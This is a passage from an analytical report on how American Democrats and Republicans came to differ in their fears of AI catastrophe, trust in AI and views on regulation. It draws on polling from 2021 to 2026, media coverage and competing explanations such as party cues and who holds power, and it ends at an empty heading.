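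In coverage of the safety of AI systems themselves, left-wing outlets tended to write about unreliable systems with weak safeguards, while right-wing outlets wrote about dangerous capabilities, loss of control and extinction. Polls might suggest the opposite, since YouGov found liberals more concerned than conservatives about AI ending the human race. But Allaham and colleagues based the contrast between outlets on examples and did not count how often each side mentioned extinction. Only about 460 of the articles came from outlets rated as right-wing, and the sample excluded paywalled material.

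By September 2026, conservative commentators were attacking other outlets' coverage of extinction. Bonilla (2026), in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, accused the first two networks of echoing "hysterical fears of an AI Apocalypse". Three days later, Graham (2026), in *BROADCAST BIAS*, an opinion article for Fox News, called the coverage the networks' latest panic and compared it to earlier alarm about global warming. Bonilla rejected the danger of extinction but pointed to another, in which powerful people exploit the public's fear of machines. He alleged that the media were campaigning for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

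Fox's coverage of AI was mixed. A week before Graham's article, *Fear of an AI Apocalypse Escalates with Dire Warnings from Tech World* (Brothers, 2026) introduced a Fox News Radio programme about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI threatened human existence. Later that month, *Fox News tries to cool conservative anger over AI* (Tesfaye, 2026), an article in the left-leaning magazine *Salon*, said that several Fox hosts were pushing back against that anger as data centres became an issue in the midterm elections. If Tesfaye is right, the hosts were trying to change opinions that many of their viewers already held.

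Other conservative media figures have been deeply alarmed by AI. Matt Walsh, a podcaster at the Daily Wire, called it "probably the greatest crisis we face as a species right now", in a post quoted in Raw Story's *'Dangerous': Steve Bannon leads MAGA civil war on Trump's AI policy*. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who now hosts a political show, sided with the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders against Trump on AI, according to WHRO's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026). The liberal watchdog Media Matters lists Bannon among more than 60 Trump allies who signed an open letter in 2026 asking the government to test and approve AI models. The broadcaster Glenn Beck signed at least one earlier letter asking for limits on AI.

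An article from the conservative outlet Blaze Media shows how people on the right can hold many fears about AI at once. It discusses whether a superintelligence would be "an evil god or antichrist that will destroy us all", whether today's chatbots are demonic, and whether their values should be "woke" or "based", a slang word for unapologetically conservative. It connects these questions to whether a few people or many will hold power. The antichrist fear resembles the rebellion picture because something hostile turns on humanity in both. But the antichrist's hostility has a supernatural source, so an off switch would not reassure a reader who thinks a demon is using the machine.

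Liberal outlets have been more inclined to link catastrophe to corporate power, as in the Common Dreams headline that put AI ending humanity next to industry "corruption". However, one headline is weak evidence, and Allaham and colleagues' data end in 2024, before the arguments of 2025 and 2026. ABC and NBC are not partisan as Common Dreams is, although Democrats trust them more than Republicans do. Their critics complained that they led the news with warnings from the technology world, which is different from blaming technology companies for a power grab.

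### Why viewing habits do not settle the matter

No published survey appears to compare people's fears of AI catastrophe by news source while controlling for political party. A simple comparison of Fox and CNN viewers would not show how the channels affected those fears, because their audiences already differ politically.

A made-up example, using the real audience shares from CECE's survey, shows how misleading it could be. In the example, 45% of 1,000 Republicans and 60% of 1,000 Democrats fear an AI disaster, regardless of what they watch.

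| Audience | Republicans | Democrats | Number who fear a disaster | Share who fear a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 560 | 200 | 372 | 49% |
| CNN | 190 | 470 | about 368 | 56% |

CNN's audience is seven points more fearful, although neither channel has changed anyone's mind. Comparing Republicans only with Republicans would remove the difference in party, but those who watch Fox probably still differ in ideology from those who don't. In Pew's figures, 73% of the No Apologies Right follow Fox, compared with 48% of the Unconventional Right. Viewers may also differ in age, religion and interest in politics.

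The influence can also run the other way. People who already fear AI may look for programmes that take the danger seriously, and producers may give audiences what they want in order to keep them. The channel someone follows is also a poor measure of what they have heard. Most surveys would put a Fox listener who heard the radio programme about the former Anthropic employee in the same category as a Fox reader who saw only Graham's article.

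In a better study, researchers would question the same people several times over a month such as September 2026, record which programmes they followed, and ask whether they expected a machine or a human to be responsible for a disaster. If fears changed among a broadcast's viewers after it aired, but not among similar people who missed it, the evidence that the broadcast had an effect would be much stronger. An experiment would provide even stronger evidence if researchers paid randomly chosen Fox viewers to watch CNN for a month, and randomly chosen CNN viewers to watch Fox, then compared them with viewers who kept to their usual channel.

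## How the gap between left and right has changed since 2021

In 2021 Republicans were more uneasy about AI than Democrats. By 2026 Democrats and liberals were more worried on most measures, but the shift varied by question. By mid-2025 the parties were equally uneasy about AI in general. Liberals came to fear extinction much more than conservatives did, and the parties switched positions on trust. They differ by only a few points on whether AI needs strict regulation. Changing a question's wording can shift answers by tens of points, so the best evidence of a trend comes from pollsters who asked similar samples the same question at different times.

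### General unease

Every year since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists the results for every year. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

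Although the overall figure stayed flat, opinion changed in both parties. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 46% in 2023 to 51% in June 2025. Over the same period, the Republican share fell nine points to 50%, so it must have been about 59% in 2023. The Republican lead of about 13 points disappeared mainly because Republicans became less worried, which accounted for nine of the roughly 14 points by which the gap moved.

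In 2021, 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, and Anderson and Bishop report that Republicans were already the more concerned party. But these figures may not be fully comparable with later ones, because Pew introduced the question that year with a short definition of AI programs, which it later dropped. The national figure hardly changed after Pew dropped the definition (37% in 2021, 38% in 2022), so the wording probably mattered little overall, though it could have affected one party more than the other.

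In Pew's latest survey, of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* breaks these answers down by age instead of party. In a year, concern rose from 47% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 52% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. Younger voters lean left, so Democrats may have become more concerned than Republicans, but age is a poor substitute for party.

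Another survey from early 2026 shows signs of a gap. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 adults what effect AI would have on the country over the next ten years, and 47% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans expected a negative effect. We can't add these figures to Pew's series, because expecting AI to harm the country is different from feeling uneasy about it in daily life.

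### Fear of extinction

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives told YouGov they were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. In the figures YouGov published in September 2026, the shares were 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives. Concern rose 19 points among liberals and fell one point among conservatives, so liberals went from 3 points below conservatives to 17 points above them.

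The one-point change among conservatives is too small to tell from chance, so there is no sign that their view changed. The gap grew because liberals moved, so calling it "polarisation" could wrongly suggest that both sides did.

These figures compare ideologies, and the gap between parties could be larger or smaller. In a YouGov survey of 2,177 adult citizens conducted between 18 February and 1 March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. This is only a rough guide to the party gap on AI, because the question didn't name AI and some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

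A wider gap appeared in the autumn. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* reports a poll of 18–21 September 2026 in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is weak evidence of how they differ on extinction, since respondents could have had lost jobs or fake videos in mind. It also counts only people who answered "very serious". If many Republicans thought the risks fairly serious, counting those answers too would narrow the gap.

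### Trust

Democrats were more likely than Republicans to trust AI in late 2024, but by the summer of 2026 this had reversed. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a series of national surveys that measure whether people have confidence in AI to act in the public interest. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had this confidence. In the summer of 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did. The figure for all adults barely changed and stood at 46%, because the two shifts offset each other.

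Rutgers surveyed 5,154 people in 2026 through an online research company, which filled quotas for age, sex, race and region but did not draw a random sample. People who answer surveys online may be more comfortable with AI than other people are. That would distort how confident each party's supporters appear, but it would be unlikely to change which party's supporters appear more confident.

Pew, which recruits people at randomly chosen addresses, found the same kind of reversal. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults on 17–23 February 2026 and repeated two questions from 2024. The share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% to 74%, while the Republican share fell from 70% to 61% (Pew Research Center, *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*). The share who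 distrusted American companies to develop AI responsibly rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats and fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans.

Answers to the question about government partly depend on who is president, and the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, soon after the change, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. More Democrats (54%) trusted the European Union to do so. Yet three months later the parties were equally uneasy about AI in daily life. So Republicans and Democrats could disagree about who should be in charge of AI while finding it equally worrying.

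Views of individual companies have diverged too. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which scores the reputations of well-known companies, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. For Anthropic it was only one point in 2026, a year in which the company angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Democrats who distrust OpenAI therefore don't necessarily distrust every AI company. (These are points on a reputation score, so they can't be compared with percentage points.)

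In the same poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said they had become more positive about AI in the past year. These self-reports are weaker evidence of change than asking the same question at different times, because people often misremember what they used to think.

The table separates the movement on each side for the questions that pollsters repeated.

| Question | Period | Change among Democrats or liberals | Change among Republicans or conservatives | Movement of the gap |
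|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 2023 to 2025 | +5 | −9 | 14 points |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov, by ideology) | 2023 to 2026 | +19 | −1 | 20 points |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI (Pew) | 2024 to 2026 | +20 | −9 | 29 points |
| Little or no confidence in AI companies (Pew) | 2024 to 2026 | +6 | −7 | 13 points |
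| Confident that AI will act in the public interest (Rutgers) | 2024 to 2026 | −12 | +11 | 23 points |

In every row, the left became more wary relative to the right. Extinction is the only topic on which nearly all the change came from one side. On companies and on AI acting in the public interest, Republicans' trust rose about as much as Democrats' trust fell.

### Regulation

The gap between the parties on regulation depends on whether people are asked what the government should do or what it has done. In Rutgers' summer 2026 survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted AI strictly regulated because of its potential risks. That five-point gap is small compared with the others, even though Republicans had become the more trusting party.

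Annenberg asked in February and March 2026 whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Majorities of both parties said "too little", but the share was 24 points higher among Democrats (77%) than Republicans (53%). Republicans were more likely to say the government had done about the right amount (39%, compared with 14% of Democrats). Few in either party thought it had done too much (9% of Democrats, 7% of Republicans).

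People who answered that question were also judging a Republican administration. Annenberg asked the same respondents whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 election, would have handled AI regulation better or worse than Trump. Among Democrats, 73% said better, and among Republicans, 68% said worse. Few of them can have known in detail what Harris would have done about AI, so many were probably saying which politician they preferred in general. A Republican who wants strict rules may be reluctant to say that Trump has failed to provide them.

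The Associated Press and NORC found a similar contrast in a poll published on 8 October 2026. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Most people in both parties still wanted the government to keep AI under human control and to protect workers. They differed more over other aims, with Republicans putting more weight on economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats putting more on the environment.

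These results each come from a single point in time, so they show how far apart the parties were on regulation in 2026, but not whether the parties had been closer before.

### A study that found no political divide

One study from October 2025 seems to contradict this. Travis M., writing for the research group Clearer Thinking, averaged each of 403 participants' ratings of 16 concerns about AI, then used a regression to estimate how well each of 12 personal characteristics predicted that average when the others stayed the same. Neither overall political outlook nor fiscal or social conservatism had a statistically significant effect. Women and more spiritual people were slightly more concerned, but the 12 characteristics together accounted for only 8% of the variation. Travis M. concluded that concern about AI had not yet been politicized.

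Two of the 16 concerns did vary with political identity. More conservative participants worried less about AI increasing inequality (a correlation of −0.22, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one) and about bias and discrimination (−0.16). A few months later, YouGov found that 70% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans were concerned about technology's effects in each of these two areas.

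Opinion may have shifted after October 2025. Travis M.'s main result fits Pew's finding that the parties were level in June 2025, and the first clear gaps in general pessimism and in fear of extinction come from surveys in 2026. If opinion did shift, the result was accurate at the time but soon became outdated.

But the measures also differ. An average of 16 concerns can hide disagreements that run in opposite directions. YouGov found Republicans more concerned than Democrats about technology's effect on moral values (75% against 63%). Averaging that answer with the one on inequality, where the gap runs the other way, would show a smaller gap than either answer does alone. Travis M.'s list also included AI that favours progressive or conservative views, which people on both sides can dislike for opposite reasons. The study did not ask about trust in the government or in companies, on which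 the parties had already begun to diverge.

The study could also have missed a modest effect. Travis M. put three political measures into the regression together. Someone who is conservative overall is usually conservative on fiscal and social matters too, and when measures overlap this much, it is hard to attribute an effect to any one of them, even if politics as a whole matters. The separate tests of each concern avoid that problem, but the study reported only correlations stronger than 0.15. By a rough calculation, the 17-point gap that YouGov found in 2026 equals a correlation of about 0.17 if the sample is half liberal and half conservative, and about 0.14 if it is split equally among liberals, moderates and conservatives, with moderates in the middle. So a gap of that size could have existed in October 2025 without appearing in the results.

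Both explanations are probably partly right. The study is good evidence that politics had no large effect on general concern in October 2025, but it does not rule out a small one. Asking a new sample about the same 16 concerns would show how much has changed since.

### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, people inside the AI industry issued a series of public warnings about AI's dangers. The Express Tribune described the poll it reported on 16 September as coming "in the wake of warnings from industry figures", and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* referred to several warnings in a single week. Fortune reported in October that the leaders of companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, though Trump opposed this.

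Most of the partisan gaps in public opinion existed before this dispute between company leaders and a Republican president began.

| Survey | When people answered | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: little or no confidence in AI companies | 17–23 February 2026 | 65% | 53% |
| YouGov: concerned that a technology will end humanity | 18 February–1 March 2026 | 46% | 37% |
| Annenberg: AI will have a negative effect on the country | 17 February–20 March 2026 | 47% | 35% |
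| Rutgers: confident that AI will act in the public interest | 5 July–1 August 2026 | 44% | 56% |
| YouGov: AI's risks are very serious | 18–21 September 2026 | 53% | 29% |
| AP-NORC: AI is developing too fast | Published 8 October 2026 | about 75% | about 50% |

The two widest gaps in the table are also the most recent. The warnings may have driven the parties further apart, but the gaps could equally be wide because of what the pollsters asked. We have no earlier results by party for either question, so we can't separate the two effects.

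Two polls give some evidence that opinion in the public as a whole did not change suddenly. In February, a Pew survey by Gottfried and colleagues found that about two-thirds of Americans thought AI was advancing too fast. In October, the AP-NORC figure was 64%. About a fifth of Pew's respondents said they were unsure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked a speed. That difference should, if anything, have raised the October figure. The total can still stay steady while the parties move in opposite directions, as happened in the Rutgers surveys.

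It is harder to tell when liberals' fear of extinction rose. YouGov published the 61% figure in September, so some of the increase may be a reaction to the warnings. But there is just one reading from 2023 and another from 2026, so the fear could also have grown gradually.

### Changed minds or changed parties?

A partisan gap can grow even if nobody changes their mind about AI. Suppose a country has 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, and half of each group fear an AI disaster.

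In the first version, ten Democrats become afraid of AI and ten Republicans stop worrying about it. In the second, nobody changes their opinion of AI, but ten Republicans who fear it become Democrats and ten Democrats who don't fear it become Republicans, perhaps because of abortion or taxes.

| | Fearful Democrats | Fearful Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0 points |
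| After 20 people change their minds | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 20 points |
| After 20 people change parties | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 20 points |

Surveys that use different samples at the start and end can produce the same numbers whether people changed their views or switched parties. Party sizes won't show the switching either if as many people join each party as leave it.

Americans' party loyalties have shifted a little. *Party Affiliation Fact Sheet (NPORS)* (Nadeem, 2026) reports that 47% of adults identified with or leaned towards the Democrats in the first half of 2026, and 43% the Republicans, after a roughly even split from 2022 to 2025. The Democrats' advantage comes mainly from people who lean towards the party without belonging to it.

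A net change this small could not explain much by itself. If Democrats grew from 45 to 47 of every 100 adults, and both new Democrats were worried about AI, the share of Democrats who were worried would rise only from 51% to 53%. Larger movements in both directions could have mostly cancelled out, but they would have had to be very large. To produce the Rutgers reversal with parties of equal size and nobody changing their mind about AI, about 12 of every 100 Democrats, all of them confident in AI, would have had to become Republicans in under two years, while the same number of Republicans who lacked confidence became Democrats. People change parties for many reasons, so they are unlikely to divide this neatly by their view of AI. Movement in and out of the independents and young people reaching voting age could explain some of the reversal, but most of it probably came from people changing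 their minds.

The same problem affects comparisons of liberals and conservatives, since people can change what they call themselves. If some worried moderates began calling themselves liberals after 2023, the liberal figure would have risen even if no one had become more afraid.

Researchers can separate the two processes by following the same people over time. Pew regularly surveys a standing panel, so it could compare what the same person said about AI in 2023 and in 2026. YouGov has records of the party its panel members named around the November 2024 election, and uses them to weight its samples. If YouGov also grouped people by that earlier answer when reporting their views of AI, later changes of party could not create a gap.

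## Why political identity changes which danger people see

Most of the people whose views of AI changed after 2023 probably did not switch parties, so something about their party must have affected how their views changed. There are four main possible explanations. Supporters may follow their party's leaders, or they may trust AI more when their own side governs it. Supporters of different parties may disagree about who will gain or lose from AI, or they may fit AI into existing disputes. The evidence is strongest for the effect of who governs, but it mostly concerns trust in institutions. Nobody has established why liberals in particular came to fear extinction.

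| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Party cues | Opinion moves after leaders speak, in the direction they want, and attaching a leader's name to a proposal changes people's answers |
| Who holds power | Trust changes sides when the presidency does, and trust in the government moves more than trust in companies |
| Winners and losers | Beliefs about jobs, wages and prices predict which policies and parties people support |
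| Values and enemies | People who are equally worried blame different culprits and want different remedies |

These explanations can all be true at once. A Democrat who lost confidence in federal oversight of AI during 2025 may have been responding to what Democratic politicians said, to who was president, or to both.

### Following the leader

A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders about what position its supporters should take. Cues should matter most when people know little about a subject, and most people know little about AI. In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues offered people in the United States, Germany and Italy a reward for picking the correct account of how chatbots work from three options (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). Only 24% correctly answered that chatbots work by prediction, fewer than the third who would have been right by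 guessing at random.

President Trump gave his supporters a clear cue on 14 September 2026, when he called the risks of AI a "hoax". He also said he was a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI and blamed a "SICK conspiracy" for efforts to limit the technology, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, writes that Trump had made the safety debate starkly personal. His position then became harder to read. In October, the Washington Examiner reported that he had announced an AI task force. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

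None of these remarks can have created the partisan gap, because surveys had already found most of it by March. But Trump had been sending other signals since he returned to office. In December 2025, he ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold money from them (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*). The timing therefore doesn't rule out earlier cues as the origin of the gap.

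*Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, found that not all Republicans had adopted Trump's view. Among Republicans, 77% approved of his job performance, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, while 18% disapproved and 42% were unsure. Asked what they prioritised in AI, 73% of Republicans chose safety and 18% chose innovation, not far from the Democrats' 80% and 10%. 42% of Republicans thought Trump put innovation first, so at least 15% must have put safety first themselves while believing that he put innovation first.

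The poll came a day or two after the remark, when many voters may not have heard of it, and "safety" is easy to favour. But other results were similar. *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026) reports that 47% of Republicans opposed data centres in polling from the same week, although Trump had called the backlash against AI a Democratic hoax. A year earlier, the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that majorities in both parties supported five regulatory proposals before Congress, soon after the White House had published a plan that opposed regulating AI.

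*The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (Skytte, 2025) isolated the effect of party cues, such as a party's name, by comparing responses to 70 real news articles about political proposals with and without the cues. Among 12,177 Americans, the cues had mostly modest effects on opinion, although earlier experiments with artificial articles had often found strong ones. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) stresses that the influence of cues varies greatly by context. Neither study focused on AI, so they don't measure how far Trump can move opinion on it.

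Battiston and colleagues tested political arguments about AI with no party attached. They randomly assigned 11,418 people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician about AI and automation, or no statement. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. People who started out positive about the technology reacted more to the pessimistic statement, and people who started out negative reacted more to the optimistic one, so the arguments brought the two groups closer together on the economic questions in the experiment. The researchers didn't include a party label, so whether one would have divided people is unknown.

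Voters may also have found it hard to tell where the parties stood. In a March 2026 poll reported by NBC News and reproduced in The Greek Courier (2026), 20% of voters said Republicans were better at handling AI and 19% said Democrats were, while 33% said neither party was good at it and 24% said the parties were about the same.

The biggest problem for the cue explanation is that the gap in fear of extinction grew because liberals became more afraid. If Republicans had been following Trump, conservatives should have become less afraid, but their level of concern hardly changed between 2023 and 2026. A cue can also work in reverse, when people move away from what an opponent says, so some liberals may have begun to take the danger seriously because Trump's administration did not. This is conjecture, but it would be easy to test by showing Democrats a reassuring statement about AI, with Trump's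 name attached for a random half of them.

### Whose government is it?

Between 2024 and February 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, Democrats lost confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and Republicans gained it. Yet the share of all adults with little or no confidence rose only from 62% to 67%, according to Pew Research Center.

Comparing these answers with those about companies helps show that control of the government mattered. Control of American companies did not change in January 2025, and the partisan gap in confidence in them moved less than half as much as the gap in confidence in the government. Something other than the presidency, or an indirect effect of it, must explain why the gap on companies moved at all.

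People may have come to see the AI companies as Trump's allies. John Gerzema, who runs the polling firm Harris, told Axios that big technology companies had looked more progressive in its reputation poll for a decade, but that the AI companies had since "all shifted to the right", except Anthropic. Anthropic, which had publicly defied the administration, ranked 15th of the 100 companies in the poll and had almost no partisan gap, while OpenAI ranked 68th and had a much wider gap. We would expect this pattern if Democrats judged AI companies partly by their relations with Trump. But a single exception is weak evidence, and the two companies differ in many other ways.

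Republicans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell while their own party was in power. According to Gallup (2026), 35% of Republicans had this trust in 2026, down from 41% in 2025. That was the largest fall of any political group, although Republicans were the group most likely to trust businesses. Pew found that Republicans had become more confident in AI companies, but its comparison started in 2024. Both results could be right if Republicans' trust rose after the election and then slipped. The two firms also asked about different things, since most businesses that use AI don't develop it.

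Who governs affects whom people trust more than it affects which policies they want. A Democrat who thinks the present government will regulate AI badly can still want strict laws, and majorities of both parties wanted them in 2026. It is harder to establish whether who governs also changes how people picture catastrophe. People who fear that elites will misuse AI would count a hostile president among those elites, so Democrats should have found that danger more believable after January 2025 and Republicans less so. Pew's survey doesn't test this, because it asked only whether the government could regulate AI effectively. Someone could doubt the government's competence without imagining that officials might use AI against the public.

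### Who gains and who pays

The political scientists Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues argue that AI's political future depends on who the public expects to gain and lose from it. In November 2023 they surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians for *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, later published in Public Opinion Quarterly. They asked whether AI would help workers or replace them, and what it would do to wages, hiring, prices and the quality of products.

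They then used latent class analysis, a method for finding hidden groups of people from their survey answers. People who expect AI to replace workers also tend to expect it to lower wages. The method assumes that such answers go together because the sample contains a few types of people, each with its own probability of giving each answer.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there are two equally common types of respondent. Type A members have an 80% chance of saying that AI will replace workers and a 70% chance of saying that it will lower wages. For type B, the chances are 15% and 20%. The probability of giving both answers is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for type A and 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for type B, so a respondent who gave both has a 95% chance (0.56 out of 0.59) of belonging to type A. In a real survey, researchers don't know these probabilities in advance, so a computer searches for the type sizes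 and answer probabilities that best fit the responses. The researchers decide how many types to keep and what to call them.

Borwein and colleagues sort people into four types. Complementers think AI will make workers more capable, and Substituters think it will replace them. Uncertains don't know what to expect. Sources differ on how to define the fourth type, Skeptics. In *Mapping the Mindsets*, Magistro (2026) calls them highly doubtful of AI's promised effects, while the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes them as people without decisive views.

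Complementers favour helping workers adapt, for example through retraining or wage insurance, which replaces part of the income people lose when they have to take a worse-paid job. Substituters favour measures that hold back change, such as taxes on automation, heavy regulation of AI and limits on immigration. Magistro adds that the types also predict how people vote, and the study concludes that beliefs about AI already divided voters along existing party lines in 2023.

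However, the Substituters' list matches neither American party's programme, since limiting immigration is a Republican cause and taxing or regulating business is more often a Democratic one. Expecting machines to take jobs therefore doesn't lead people to one party's remedies. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) suggests that voters apply their party's existing positions on unions, business and free markets to the new technology. If so, party partly determines how people respond to the belief that AI will take jobs.

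An article by the researchers, reproduced in Vandenbroeck's *The Coming AI Backlash*, supports this reading. They showed each respondent four scenarios, drawn at random from 81, in which AI or moving jobs abroad changed employment and prices. In one scenario, smartphone prices halved, a quarter of factory jobs disappeared and the number of data science jobs grew by 25%. Respondents then rated five policies from 1 (strong opposition) to 5 (strong support). Retraining came first overall, averaging about 4, followed by regulation. But among Republicans, limits on immigration averaged 4.0, the highest of any policy, and trade restrictions averaged 3.5, about the same as retraining. *Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Globalization*, by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, also describes an emerging partisan divide in the United States and suggests that voters may care about prices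 as well as jobs.

By 2026, 40% of Democrats expected AI to harm their own career opportunities and wages, compared with 32% of Republicans, according to the Axios Harris poll. Some of that gap reflects age, since younger voters lean left and worry more about entry-level jobs.

All this evidence is about the economy, and someone who fears losing a job to AI does not necessarily fear that it will kill everyone. The study also cannot show whether people formed their view of AI before or after they chose a party. Magistro plans four more surveys of 2,000 people each over 18 months, which should show whether the beliefs change differently in the two parties.

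### Old enemies

Republicans and Democrats may also be equally alarmed about AI but blame different people for the danger. This idea fits well with the different portrayals of the elite in American politics, which range from billionaires to progressive engineers. Research on jobs offers some experimental evidence for it. According to the article that Vandenbroeck reproduces, the political scientist Nicole Wu found that Americans who read that robots threaten jobs blamed foreigners in ways that differed by party, with Republicans becoming markedly more hostile to immigrants and Democrats turning against trade.

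DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested how people respond to a chatbot after being told it is biased against their party. They had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT for three rounds. ChatGPT was 28% less persuasive to participants who had first read a short message indicating this bias than to those who had read a neutral message. This is good evidence that an accusation of bias makes people resist a chatbot. It fits the conservative fear of AI that promotes progressive opinions, and a Democrat could have the same fear about a chatbot owned by a Trump ally. But DiGiuseppe and Robison did not measure fear of a political takeover.

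In polls, Republicans give higher priority than Democrats to restricting the sharing of AI with adversaries such as China. The reason is less certain. Republicans may see China as a greater threat than Democrats do, or they may have heard more about it from their leaders.

Distrust of billionaires and corporations is less partisan than the contrast between left and right suggests. According to Tech Policy Press' *Mapping California's AI Tribes From Optimists to Alarmed Populists*, nearly six in ten Californians surveyed said corporations and ultra-elites would benefit most from AI, most often naming Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman. One Republican-leaning voter said, "If you don't own the corporation, you're screwed." A national poll asked people to choose between helping workers who lose jobs to AI and giving technology companies incentives to innovate. Half of Trump voters and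 67% of Kamala Harris voters chose the workers, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*.

Sanders and Schneier think the conflict over AI is better described as populism against institutions than as humans against machines. They point to progressives and Trump supporters who campaign together against data centres. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 19*, similarly argues that AI unites parts of the labour left and the populist right while dividing wealthy donors. Penta Group's *Both Parties Agree on AI, Just Not Why* (2026) gives the example of a joint letter in which the progressive senator Elizabeth Warren and the Republican senator Josh Hawley demanded that data centres disclose their energy use. These observations are about politicians and activists, and nobody has tested whether ordinary voters' fears of AI divide the same way.

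Values also don't predict some opinions we would expect them to. Democrats trust the police less than Republicans do, yet one study found Democrats more willing to support police use of AI to predict crime. Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, has registered an experiment that may help separate economic loyalties from cultural ones. Participants reflect on their economic group, their cultural group, or neither, then divide $100 among organisations that deal with different consequences of AI. The plan was to finish by November 2026 with 600 to 800 people, enough to detect only fairly large differences between groups.

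### How an issue acquires a party

Voters can't follow their party on AI until its politicians take a position, and for some years they mostly didn't. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied that period in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, using a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states, conducted in late 2021 and early 2022, and debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad support for AI regulation across parties, even for kinds of regulation that usually divide the parties. They also identified four partisan triggers that can turn a new issue into a party dispute.

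| Trigger | Less likely to divide the parties | More likely to divide them |
|---|---|---|
| How politicians define the problem | A new technical problem | A new case of an old injustice or of government overreach |
| Which policy tool they propose | A study or a task force | Binding rules, new taxes or a large new agency |
| Who takes part | Academics whom both parties find credible | Civil-rights groups or technology executives |
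| Which field of policy it joins | Planning for natural disasters | Criminal justice or consumer protection |

Legislators would have a lot of freedom in how they framed the blackout from the start of this report. One could treat it as an engineering failure, call professors as witnesses and ask the energy committee for a study. Another could treat it as corporate abuse, invite campaigners to testify and propose breaking up the company that built the AI system. The second approach would give Republicans several reasons to object before anyone discussed what the AI had done. Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for placing an issue in whichever policy field offers the best chance of success.

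The researchers argue that agreement became harder as AI moved into areas that one party already regarded as its own, lobbyists became better organised, and legislators turned from mild measures to stronger ones. This is plausible, and it would explain why clear cues came late. But only about 2% of the 7,355 legislators they invited took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. The case studies also cover only laws that passed, not bills that died in party fights, so the early period may look more harmonious than it was.

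*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that support for regulating AI among Republican local officials rose from 43% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. This moved them closer to the Democrats' position, which suggests that a striking new technology can narrow a partisan gap if leaders haven't yet told their supporters what to think of it.

### Trump's voters disagree

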